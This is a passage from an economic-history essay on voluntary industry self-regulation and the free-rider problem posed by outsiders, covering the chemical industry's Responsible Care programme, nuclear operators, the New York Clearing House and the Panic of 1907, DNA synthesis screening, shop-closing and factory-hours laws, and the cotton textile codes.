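The results for accidents are much more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same period. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

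The larger estimate relies on the assumption that pressure over pollution makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its accidents. A company under such pressure might become more careful in general, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. But both estimates show fewer accidents, so the programme probably did make plants somewhat safer.

One likely reason a programme would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion is conspicuous and expensive for the plant's owner, while few people notice slightly higher routine emissions. The industry also feared another Bhopal more than anything else.

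### Who gained from the programme

An accident at one company can be costly for its competitors. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. In the chemical industry, they found that accidents did more harm to other firms after a major crisis, and less after Responsible Care began. The programme also seemed to reduce the harm that members' accidents did to the wider industry.

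So outsiders gained from Responsible Care without joining it, partly because the public was less alarmed, though not necessarily safer. King and Lenox note that overfishing hurts fishermen directly, whereas pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation. A fishermen's union therefore has to protect the fish, but a chemical association can help its members by improving the public's opinion of them, whether or not they pollute less.

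*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data to compare two possible reasons why firms would join Responsible Care if outsiders shared its main benefit. Firms might have joined for something that only members received, or to keep a programme going that helped the whole industry. The evidence fitted the second reason better, which suggests that members-only benefits mattered less than they appeared to.

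Joining can make sense for a very large company even if nobody else joins and there is no label. In the invented example, a firm five times as big as the others might gain 5 from the improved reputation that its own membership brings, which is more than the cost of 4. Lenox thought that leading companies such as Dow and DuPont were in this position, and that the programme would probably have collapsed if they had left.

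Members did receive at least one benefit that outsiders didn't. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, carries out some inspections after accidents or complaints and plans others in advance. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections than outsiders, and possibly gentler ones. Members were no less likely to be inspected overall, but planned inspections are stricter, so members still got significantly less attention from the agency.

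A benefit like this helps recruit members. But it is most valuable to a company with something to hide, and during the programme's first decade such a company could get it without doing much.

### Free riders and poor performers

Some firms stayed outside and benefited from the better reputation that the leading companies had built for the industry, while some poor performers joined to hide their poor performance. Lenox found that the free riders on Responsible Care were mostly small firms or firms that made few chemicals, and he doubted that their absence bothered the public much. Poor performers inside the programme did more damage because they shared the leaders' label, which made it harder for the leaders to stand out.

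However, not every outsider was a free rider, since a few firms reduced pollution without joining. Some had environmental programmes that membership would have disrupted. Others may have thought that being listed with so many dirty companies would harm their reputation.

The two problems need different remedies, and each remedy can make the other problem worse. An association can deal with poor performers by checking its members and expelling those that don't comply. But expulsion turns a bad member into an outsider, and strict checks make membership more burdensome for everyone. The association can attract outsiders by making membership more valuable, but that also attracts more firms that only want to hide poor performance.

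Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting poor performers had a history of expelling members, and the others did not. With only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain this pattern, but it is consistent with the theory.

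Competition from outsiders doesn't seem to have been Responsible Care's main weakness. Membership in King and Lenox's data grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and they found no sign that clean companies were leaving. But a rule that lets each company set its own targets may cost very little to follow, which would give outsiders little advantage over members. The programme's survival therefore doesn't show that a demanding standard could have survived the same competition.

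### Outside auditors

The association gradually added checks. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, describe a voluntary review that began in 1996 and didn't check a plant's emissions or its compliance with the law. In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification started in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007.

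One reason for the change was that government rules had grown to cover most of the activities in the original programme, from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002. Outsiders now had to do most of what members had once promised to do voluntarily, so people could no longer infer much about a company from its membership.

King thought his research with Lenox had also helped. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the industry resisted their findings at first but then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members. He believed later research showed signs of improvement.

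Studies that compared members with outsiders before and after certification have been less encouraging. In the final version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. There may also have been less to improve once the law covered most of the programme.

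What the auditors check may matter more. They confirm that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but they don't require any particular level of emissions, so a company with high emissions can pass.

The association modelled its audits on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that about 250,000 facilities had adopted by 2010. Research on the standard is more positive. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that those that adopted it improved their compliance with government regulations. Studies of its effect on emissions have had mixed results. Each company decides for itself whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas every member of the chemical association had to accept an audit, so the chemical audits covered more companies that had no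 interest in changing.

The American Chemistry Council now requires more than 250 companies to renew their certification every three years. According to its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. The report gives no figure for outsiders, so readers cannot tell from it whether membership made any difference.

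### The nuclear operators

American nuclear power companies had a similar problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety, and its first chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

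INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. Twice, INPO showed the commission its own assessment of a member. The commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Nuclear operators that ignored INPO risked losing the income from their plants, a heavier penalty than the embarrassment at a meeting that chemical companies risked by ignoring Responsible Care.

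INPO also faced few outsiders, because only a small number of companies ran reactors and new operators needed a licence. Government regulation limited competition between power companies, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that spent less.

These advantages also make it hard to measure how much INPO achieved. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every firm in an industry joins a programme at the same time, hardly any non-members are left for comparison. The commission was also regulating the same plants throughout, and might have made many of them safer without INPO. King and Lenox nevertheless used the comparison with Responsible Care to suggest that a voluntary programme may need informed outsiders, such as a regulator or independent inspectors, who can find out what each member is doing and penalise those that break their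 promises.

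## When one outsider can cause the harm: bank reserves and DNA screening

American nuclear operators had few outsiders to worry about. New York's banks had many before the Panic of 1907, and so do the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA today. Both groups adopted voluntary rules to prevent harm that one careless competitor could cause, so firms outside the rules mattered out of proportion to their market share.

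### Harm that adds up and harm that needs one supplier

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a group's protection sometimes equals the smallest contribution any member makes, rather than the sum of all contributions, as economists had traditionally assumed. He imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall on his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

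Suppose an industry has 100 equal suppliers and 80 of them follow a safety rule perfectly. If the rule stops them polluting, it removes 80 per cent of the industry's pollution. But if the harm comes from a dangerous buyer, he needs only one supplier to accept his order. If he asks ten at random, he will find a willing one about nine times in ten.

| Suppliers following the rule | Pollution that remains | Chance that the buyer finds a seller |
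|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 80 | 20% | 90% |
| 95 | 5% | 42% |
| 99 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

Each new member cuts pollution by the same amount, but most of the protection against a dangerous buyer comes from the last few suppliers to join. This assumes that a refusal has no consequences for the buyer. If suppliers report the orders they refuse, and the police stop half of the refused buyers before they try again, only about a third of dangerous buyers find a seller, even if 20 suppliers ignore the rule.

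Cooperation can also be easier when harm depends on the least careful firm. Suppose ten firms can each spend 4 on safety, and complete protection is worth 5 to every firm. If each firm's spending adds a tenth of the protection, a firm gets back only 0.5 for its 4, so no firm spends. If protection depends on the worst firm and the other nine have already spent their 4, the tenth gets the full 5 for its 4. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this theory on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. The results strongly supported its prediction that people free ride least when the smallest contribution decides the outcome.

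However, the tenth firm pays only because it would suffer from the harm. If the victims are mostly strangers and the firm would lose only 1, it won't spend 4 to prevent the harm. The other nine are then paying for protection they don't get, so they have a reason to stop.

### The reserve rule of 1903

The New York Clearing House was an association of banks that exchanged cheques drawn on one another each day and settled the differences. In a panic it issued loan certificates, which members could use instead of cash to pay each other, leaving them more cash for depositors. No bank can repay all its depositors at once, and a failure at one can start a run on others. Each bank therefore had reason to care how much cash its competitors held.

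National banks in New York had to keep reserves equal to 25 per cent of their deposits. Trust companies originally managed estates and investments, but by 1900 they were taking deposits and making loans much as banks did, under looser state rules. They kept only 2 or 3 per cent of their assets in cash, according to American Heritage, so they could pay depositors more interest. If loans earned 5 per cent, a bank that kept a quarter of its deposits in cash would earn $3.75 on every $100. A trust company that kept 3 per cent would earn $4.85.

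Many trust companies cleared their cheques through a member bank without belonging to the Clearing House. In 1903 the Clearing House told them that to keep this arrangement they must hold cash equal to 5 per cent of their deposits, rising to between 10 and 15 per cent the following year. At 15 per cent, the trust company in the example would earn $4.25 on every $100, so the rule would cost it 60 cents.

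Most trust companies gave up the service instead. Bayles, in *A History of the Origin and Development of Banks and Banking*, also records that some withdrew because of the reserve requirement. Trust companies could manage without easy clearing because their depositors wrote fewer cheques than bank customers did. The Clearing House controlled a bottleneck, as Hollywood's studios did, but in ordinary times these outsiders didn't need clearing badly enough to accept the reserve requirement.

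*The Bank Panic of 1907* (Moen and Tallman, 1992) reports that trust company assets grew by 244 per cent in the decade before the panic, compared with 97 per cent for national banks and 82 per cent for state banks. Much of this growth came before 1903, so the trusts' escape from the new rule can't explain all of it. By 1907 the Clearing House's 52 members held more than $1 billion in deposits, while 33 banks and trust companies outside it held almost $800 million.

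The outsiders' share of deposits understates the danger. Tallman and Moen, in *Lessons from the Panic of 1907*, found that unequal regulation had concentrated riskier assets in the less regulated institutions, mainly the trusts. In earlier panics, the big banks had calmed the market for call loans, which lenders can demand back at any time. Moen and Tallman (2014), in *Outside Lending in the NYC Call Loan Market*, found that growing lending by trust companies and banks from other parts of the country weakened the big banks' influence over this market.

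### October 1907

On 16 October a group of speculators tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors began withdrawing money from banks connected with the speculators. These banks belonged to the Clearing House, which examined their books, insisted on new management, and then supported them.

The Knickerbocker Trust Company, the third-largest trust in the city, had no such protection. Its president had business ties to one of the speculators' associates. On 21 October the National Bank of Commerce announced that it would stop clearing the Knickerbocker's cheques. The next day the Knickerbocker paid out about $8 million in a few hours and closed. The Clearing House would not help a non-member, and the financier J. P. Morgan declined because his examiners couldn't establish in time whether the company was solvent. It reopened the following March, so it may have been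 sounder than it looked.

Depositors then ran on other trusts, including the Trust Company of America on 23 October. This time Morgan and the largest banks lent the trust money. The Clearing House began issuing loan certificates to its members on 26 October. Morgan also wanted the stronger trust companies to rescue the weaker ones, but they had no organisation like the Clearing House, and according to Financial History (2023) he struggled for weeks to create one. In early November he gathered their presidents in his library and kept them there until they agreed to contribute $25 million.

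The Clearing House's main sanction against outsiders was to withhold help in a crisis. Carrying out this threat was dangerous for members too, because a run on the trusts could easily spread to banks. A cartel that threatens to flood its own market faces the same problem. The large banks helped the Trust Company of America only after they had seen how fast panic could spread when the Knickerbocker failed. An outsider that expects such a rescue has less reason to pay for reserves in advance.

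### How much the trusts were to blame

Moen and Tallman's 1992 study found that loans and deposits in New York contracted only at the trust companies. The members' reserves therefore seem to have protected their own business reasonably well, unlike the high stretches of sea wall on Hirshleifer's island. But Frydman and Hilt found in *The Panic of 1907* that companies that depended on the trusts with the worst deposit losses performed worse during the crisis and afterwards.

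Low reserves are only part of the explanation for the runs. Moen and Tallman (1995), in *Clearinghouse Access and Bank Runs*, compared New York with Chicago, where trust companies belonged to the local clearing house and could draw on its members' pooled reserves. Chicago's trusts escaped large withdrawals. Moen and Tallman concluded that New York's trusts suffered because depositors saw that the trusts had no such access. If so, the Clearing House might have prevented much of the damage by offering easier terms in 1903. But Chicago's financial market was much smaller, and the scandal was in New York, so the comparison can't prove that lack of access caused the New York runs.

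The panic had other causes. The economy was already in recession. Insurance claims from the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 had drawn gold out of London, and the Bank of England had raised interest rates and discouraged lending to Americans. Money in New York was usually tight in autumn, when farmers needed cash for the harvest. Frydman and Hilt also found that some depositors withdrew their money because they wrongly believed their trust company was involved in the scandal. Larger reserves might have helped a trust survive longer, but they couldn't have prevented the rumour.

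After the panic of 1907, New York State raised reserve requirements for trust companies, and in 1911 the Clearing House admitted them as members. The bankers also changed their minds about a central bank. Moen and Tallman, in *The Panic of 1907*, argue that the idea became more attractive to Clearing House members because the crisis had started mainly among institutions outside their control. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913.

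### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories buy DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Researchers use it to develop vaccines, drugs and crops, but someone could also try to order DNA that codes for a dangerous virus or toxin. Companies that screen orders compare each one with databases of such sequences. If there is a match, an expert looks into the customer and the intended use before the company decides whether to fill the order.

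Companies began DNA screening voluntarily in the early 2000s. They feared that a single misuse would discredit the whole industry, and they hoped to influence any regulation that followed. Seven firms formed a consortium in 2006, but it became inactive because it relied on volunteers (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). A group of German firms then drafted a code that required human experts to review suspicious matches.

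Expert review was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper standard in which software would check orders against a fixed list, with no human analysis. The journal Nature called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper method was weaker than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it by September. In November the same two firms joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a protocol very similar to the German one.

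So competition didn't lower the standard, at least in 2009. The few firms involved were large and visible to scientists and governments, and they probably cared more about their reputations than about the savings. Their behavior gives little reason to expect the same of a small supplier that few people have heard of.

The consortium's protocol requires members to screen orders and customers, refuse or report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Members may supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to customers doing legitimate research at recognised institutions.

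### How much of the market screens

The five founding companies claimed to have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. A later consortium statement on SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* page gives the same figure for a larger membership. Both are the industry's own estimates. The figure didn't change as companies joined, which suggests that it is approximate or that capacity outside the consortium grew too.

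Screening looks much less common when we count companies instead of capacity. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify from public information. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The two figures are compatible, because a few big companies could easily have most of the capacity. But for weakest-link harm, the number of companies that don't screen matters more than their output, since a dangerous order might be quite small.

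Little is known about suppliers outside the consortium, but many don't seem to be avoiding screening on purpose. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers said their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of these countries have clear rules. Cost also discourages smaller companies. Some of China's biggest suppliers take part in the consortium even though China has no national screening policy.

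The cost of screening has grown relative to the price of DNA. Companies told the US government in 2020 that synthesis was getting steadily cheaper while expert staff remained expensive. If checking an order costs $10, it adds 2 per cent to the cost of a $500 order but 20 per cent to a $50 one. Free screening software is available, but a company still needs someone to investigate the matches.

Gammack, who heads a company that screens DNA orders, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue. A supplier who skips it, he says, may win the order. He has a commercial interest in rules that would burden such competitors, but Zakaria and colleagues describe the same advantage. They add that suppliers with little or no screening may attract customers whose orders would raise questions elsewhere. A small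 share of the market could therefore receive a large share of the dangerous orders. New York's trust companies became riskier than the banks in a similar way.

Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In a 2024 test, researchers placed orders they thought suppliers should have stopped. Nearly all the suppliers filled them, and consortium members did little better than outsiders. The consortium called the study misleading, saying its members had screened correctly and knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Zakaria and colleagues describe the buyer as a fictitious organisation without a laboratory, so it is unclear how much reassurance the suppliers had. The test supports stricter standards as well as wider coverage.

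How much gaps in screening matter depends partly on how dangerous mail-order DNA is. Some researchers think mandatory screening would be mostly for show, because institutions already oversee their scientists and turning DNA into a working pathogen takes considerable skill. Others think AI is reducing the skill required. No supplier's failure to screen is known to have caused an outbreak, so this case is evidence of gaps in protection but, unlike the Panic of 1907, not of harm caused by them.

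Partial screening is probably worth more than the simple weakest-link calculation implies, because a refused buyer may give up, or the supplier may report him. Zakaria and colleagues therefore recommend helping companies start with basic checks instead of demanding the most advanced screening from everyone at once.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set a goal that more than 80 per cent of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030. They write for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds this work. They also want to keep it unclear which suppliers might let a bad order through. Trade associations often press laggards by naming them publicly, but here a list of names could help the people screening is meant to stop.

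### Conditions on public money

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and tried to strengthen it in 2024 through a condition on federal life sciences funding. Researchers with this funding would have had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that said they followed a new screening framework. In May 2025, shortly after the condition was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and some researchers were unsure which rules still applied.

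The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy DNA and the machines that make it only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will check screening systems and test suppliers instead of relying on the suppliers' own assurances. Researchers who break the rule can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

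This approach influences suppliers through their customers. A company that sells to both public and private laboratories may find it simpler to screen every order. But according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy may therefore remove most unscreened orders while leaving a few suppliers that specialise in them. Another president could also revise the policy, and the agency's new duties depend on Congress funding them.

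### Proposals to cover every supplier

A Senate bill introduced in January 2026, S. 3741, would close this gap by requiring every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States to screen its orders and customers. In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by one of the letter's organisers. NSCEB (2026), a national commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories.

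The AI executives had reason to sign because screening could stop a dangerous design from becoming physical material, even if an AI model without safeguards had helped produce it. The rule was also easy for them to support because DNA companies would bear most of the cost. The manufacturers' signatures are better evidence that firms inside a voluntary scheme wanted the law to cover their competitors.

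Large manufacturers may also benefit if the rules are too expensive for small ones. Mehta and Hopkins support mandatory screening but warn of this risk in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) finds the concern largely unpersuasive because the market has many competitors, screening tools are cheap, and regulators could adapt the requirements to different kinds of business. Cheap tools help, but screening also requires expert staff, so a small supplier would probably still need some shared service or public support.

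A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to committee. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. NTI wants legislators to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

Even a complete American law would leave foreign suppliers free to sell unscreened DNA to foreign customers. American buyers account for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of purchases worldwide. Mehta and Hopkins think a US requirement could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to screen to keep their American customers. The European Union is considering its own mandate, which it expects to adopt in 2027. It would include fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. New Zealand's bill has stalled, and Britain's guidance is still voluntary.

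## Why members ask the state to bind outsiders: the history of working hours

The DNA manufacturers who asked Congress to make screening compulsory wanted the law to cover competitors their association could not bind, much as guilds had lobbied rulers to suppress rural weavers. Employers and shopkeepers have long made similar requests about working hours. In *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill explained why such requests can be sincere.

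### Mill's nine-hour day

In Mill's example, factory workers work ten hours a day and would earn the same, or nearly the same, if everyone worked nine. They would all prefer the shorter day. But a worker who refuses to work more than nine hours while the others work ten will lose either his job or a tenth of his pay, so nobody wants to be the first to cut his hours.

An agreement among the workers may not solve the problem. Suppose they earn 90 pence for ten hours, or 9 pence an hour. If they all cut their day to nine hours and still earn 90 pence, the hourly rate is 10 pence, and a worker who goes back to ten hours earns 100 pence. As more workers go back, the rate falls towards 9 pence, and anyone still working nine hours ends up with 81 pence. Eventually they all work ten hours for 90 pence again.

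Mill did not think this was bound to happen. If only a few workers wanted the longer day, they could work it while the rest kept their nine hours, which he thought would be the best outcome. A law would be necessary only if so many people chose long hours that the others had to follow. He said he was not recommending such a law. He wanted to answer the objection that people are the best judges of their own interests, by showing that they may need the law to act on their own judgment.

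His argument holds only in trades where nearly everyone really wants the rule and the few who don't can force the others to give it up.

### The potters' petition

In the early 1860s about 11,000 people under eighteen worked in the Staffordshire potteries, and 4,500 of them were between eight and twelve years old. They usually worked eleven or twelve hours a day. Many carried freshly moulded plates into drying rooms heated to between 120 and 130 degrees Fahrenheit.

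In September 1863, the magazine Once a Week reported that twenty-six of the principal firms in one trade had asked the Home Secretary to bring it under the Factory Act, which limited children's hours. Marx's *Capital Volume One* names Josiah Wedgwood & Sons as one of them. The firms said they deplored the harm to the children but couldn't prevent it by an agreement among manufacturers, because only some employers would consent. The minister who introduced the resulting bill quoted this statement to Parliament, according to the official record of debates (Hansard, *Bill 55 Second Reading*).

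The district had 180 factories, so the petitioners owned a small share of them, though they probably produced a much larger share of the output. They never tried an agreement, so the case is evidence of what employers expected competition to do, which is weaker than evidence of its actual effects.

The firms also had a problem unrelated to competition. Adult potters, rather than the firms, employed many of the children. Some of these men stayed away from work on Monday and Tuesday, then kept their young helpers late for the rest of the week. Manufacturers told government commissioners that they couldn't stop this without risking disorder and delayed orders. A firm with no competitors might still have welcomed a law that stopped the practice.

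The law probably cost small firms more than large ones. Small manufacturers said they couldn't afford machines to replace the children who turned the potters' wheels. But the petitioners didn't get quite the law they wanted. Staffordshire MPs said the manufacturers would prefer a ban on employing children under ten, with looser limits after that, but the government proposed to let children start at eight, work only half-time and go to school. One supporter of the bill, Charles Adderley, had called factory legislation a protection of "the good manufacturer against the bad". Parliament passed the bill in 1864, and it applied to every pottery in the country.

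### Two hundred and fifty drapers

In the 1880s, when many British shop assistants worked more than 80 hours a week, associations of tradesmen tried to persuade their neighbours to close earlier. Sir John Lubbock, a banker and MP who campaigned for a closing law, described one attempt in an 1888 debate recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*. All 250 drapers in a district of South London agreed to close early. Then a newcomer opened a shop and kept it open late. His neighbour soon did the same, and within a few weeks only the members of the association's committee were still closing early.

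The agreement at first covered every shop, but it failed because of one outsider with a tiny share of the trade. Evening shoppers go to whichever shop is open, so the newcomer could take much of his neighbour's late trade, and the neighbour, if he then stayed open too, could take the next shop's. In the partial-cartel model, by contrast, one small firm in an industry of 250 would hardly affect the others. Lubbock was an advocate and may have picked his best story, though he said the same thing had happened repeatedly.

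Most shopkeepers seem to have wanted shorter hours. In Holloway and Finsbury Park, an association canvassed more than 400 tradesmen and found that 95 per cent favoured closing at eight. In Liverpool, 1,770 shops supported a closing law and 200 opposed it. Lubbock's opponents had less evidence. One MP said tradesmen in St Pancras were seven to one against, but he had asked only 88 of them.

Voluntary closing worked in some shops. An MP said in a 1903 debate that the better-class shops closed at a reasonable hour and gave their assistants a weekly half-holiday, but that voluntary effort had had no practical effect on very poor shops (Hansard, 1903). Their customers probably explain much of the difference. Wealthy people could shop during the day, so a fashionable shop gained little by staying open late. Poor families often couldn't shop until the husband came home with his wages, so a shop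 that stayed open for them could do very well.

Co-operative stores don't fit this explanation, because they evidently served working people in poor districts without such long hours. H. H. Asquith, the future prime minister, said in the same debate that these stores made good profits and rarely kept their staff for more than 65 hours a week. Customers owned the stores and shared the profits, which may have made them more willing to shop early.

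### A law that needed volunteers

Parliament rejected Lubbock's 1888 bill by a large majority. It eventually passed the Shop Hours Act of 1904, which let a local council fix a closing hour for a trade if two-thirds of the shopkeepers affected agreed. The closing hour then also bound those who had not agreed.

The act achieved very little in its first two years. A minister reported in Hansard (1907) that councils had made 112 closing orders, covering 9,000 shops and perhaps 15,000 of the country's 800,000 shop assistants, and that 364 local authorities had done nothing. Hairdressers accounted for more orders than all other trades combined, and one order let them stay open until 11:55 p.m. on Saturday.

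Councils could refuse to make an order, and many of the orders they did make covered too small an area. In Dover, 24 of the 28 hairdressers asked for an order, but the council said they hadn't made a case. Salford had to revoke an order because neighbouring Manchester would not adopt the same hours. London had 29 separate authorities, so a shopkeeper might have to close while a competitor across the street stayed open. The outsiders were now shops beyond a council's boundary instead of shops that had refused to join an association.

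Lubbock foresaw this in 1888, when he said that closing shops in Manchester alone would send the late trade just beyond the borough. He also said that foreign competition, a common objection to the Factory Acts, didn't affect shops. A national closing law would cover every competing shop, while national laws rarely cover all of a manufacturer's competitors. The *Shops Act 1911* (1911) made a weekly half-holiday compulsory for most shops, but it also stopped councils from setting a closing hour earlier than seven.

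### Night work in the cotton mills

American cotton manufacturers had a much larger association than London's drapers and a more complicated motive. Textile mills went from a combined profit of $212 million in 1919 to a loss of $43 million in 1926, according to the North Carolina History Project's *Cotton Textile Institute*. Manufacturers founded the Cotton-Textile Institute that year, and two-thirds of them joined. The industry had built too many mills during the First World War, and many owners ran their machines day and night to spread their costs.

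Mills in the South could do this more easily because unions were weaker and labour laws looser there. In a 1927 survey of companies that had moved there, one reported running its mill for 48 hours a week in the North and 115 in the South. During the 1920s the number of spindles, the usual measure of a mill's capacity, rose by 19 per cent in the South and fell by 28.5 per cent in New England.

In the winter of 1930–31 the institute persuaded a majority of mills to stop employing women and minors at night. *Hours, Earnings, and Employment in Cotton Mills* (Best 1933) reports that these mills also agreed to run no more than 55 hours a week on the day shift and 50 on the night shift. Storrs (2011) shows that the institute mainly wanted the night-work rule to reduce output, especially in the South. Men's jobs in a mill depended on work that women usually did, and the institute expected mills to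 find it too expensive to replace the women. It presented the rule as a humane measure and hoped that a humanitarian plan would be less likely to provoke a prosecution under competition law.

The institute had sought agreement from 75 per cent of the industry before starting the plan. More than 80 per cent complied, according to People's World's *Today in women's history*. The institute then asked states to ban night work for women by law, which would have covered the remaining mills. In 1931 the governors of Florida, Virginia, New Mexico and several other states refused. The National Woman's Party had campaigned against such laws because they took jobs from women without restricting men.

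In a survey for the US Women's Bureau, Best found that 98 of 132 South Carolina mills were running at night in the spring of 1932. Of these, 44 employed women on the night shift and 54 used only men. The institute had apparently overestimated how hard it would be to replace women, perhaps because the Depression had left so many men looking for work. The most common schedule kept the machines running for 110 hours a week.

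The limits on hours did no better. Of the 96 mills that reported their night schedule, 66 ran a night shift of 55 hours, five more than the agreed limit. Most mills kept to 55 hours on the day shift, but state law already required that.

Best didn't record which mills had signed, so some of those employing women at night may have been members breaking their promise. There is also no comparable count from just before the agreement, so some mills may have given up night work because of it without this showing in the figures. But after a year the agreement clearly hadn't ended night work for women in South Carolina, and it had done even less to stop mills from running at night.

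### The federal code

By the spring of 1933 the institute's directors wanted a much stricter rule that would limit workers to 40 hours a week and machines to 80. George Sloan, the institute's head, could get support from mills with only 10 million of the industry's 30 million spindles, Time reported. The rule most mills had accepted two years earlier had let them keep running at night, but the new one would have cut the most common schedule in South Carolina by more than a quarter.

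President Roosevelt made Mill's argument on the radio that May. He said that about 90 per cent of cotton manufacturers would probably agree to end very low wages, long hours and child labour, but their agreement would be useless if the other 10 per cent carried on. In June Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let an industry write a code that bound all its firms once the president approved it. The first code, for cotton textiles, took effect in July 1933. It included both limits that Sloan had struggled to win support for, banned workers under sixteen, and set a minimum wage of $12 a week in the South and $13 in the North.

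The voluntary agreement had lasted a little over two years, and compliance was far from complete. The code lasted less than two years. In 1934 manufacturers used it to cut machine hours by a quarter for several weeks because they had too much unsold cloth. Workers lost pay and complained that mills were evading the code, and several hundred thousand of them went on strike that September.

A court ruling ended the code, not competition. In May 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry business in Brooklyn and had broken the code for their own trade. The court held that Congress had given the president too much power to make law and had exceeded its authority over commerce between states. The ruling ended all the industry codes. Limits on hours in cotton mills were voluntary again until Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act in 1938.

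### Raising rivals' costs

A firm may also ask for a law because the law will hurt its competitors more than itself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in a 1983 paper. A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own production costs if the rule raises the market price by more.

Suppose a large firm can make up to 1,000 units at a cost of $8 each. Many small firms make the same product at a cost of $10 each. Competition among the small firms brings the price to $10, so the large firm makes a profit of $2 a unit. The table compares two safety rules.

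| | No rule | Rule costs every firm $1 a unit | Rule costs the large firm $1 and small firms $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms' cost | $10 | $11 | $13 |
| Market price | $10 | $11 | $13 |
| Large firm's cost | $8 | $9 | $9 |
| Large firm's profit on 1,000 units | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

The large firm has no financial reason to support a rule that costs everyone the same. But the firm doubles its profit if the rule costs small firms three times as much, perhaps because they have to buy the same equipment and spread the expense over fewer sales. Customers pay $3 more and buy less, so some of the small firms close. The rule might still make the product safer.

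After 1950 the United Mine Workers and the large American coal companies negotiated wages for the whole industry. Large mines had more machinery and needed less labour for each ton, so a uniform wage increase raised their costs less than those of small mines. In court, a small Tennessee company accused the union and the large producers of planning to drive small mines out of business. It said they had also persuaded the Labor Secretary to set a high minimum wage for firms supplying coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer.

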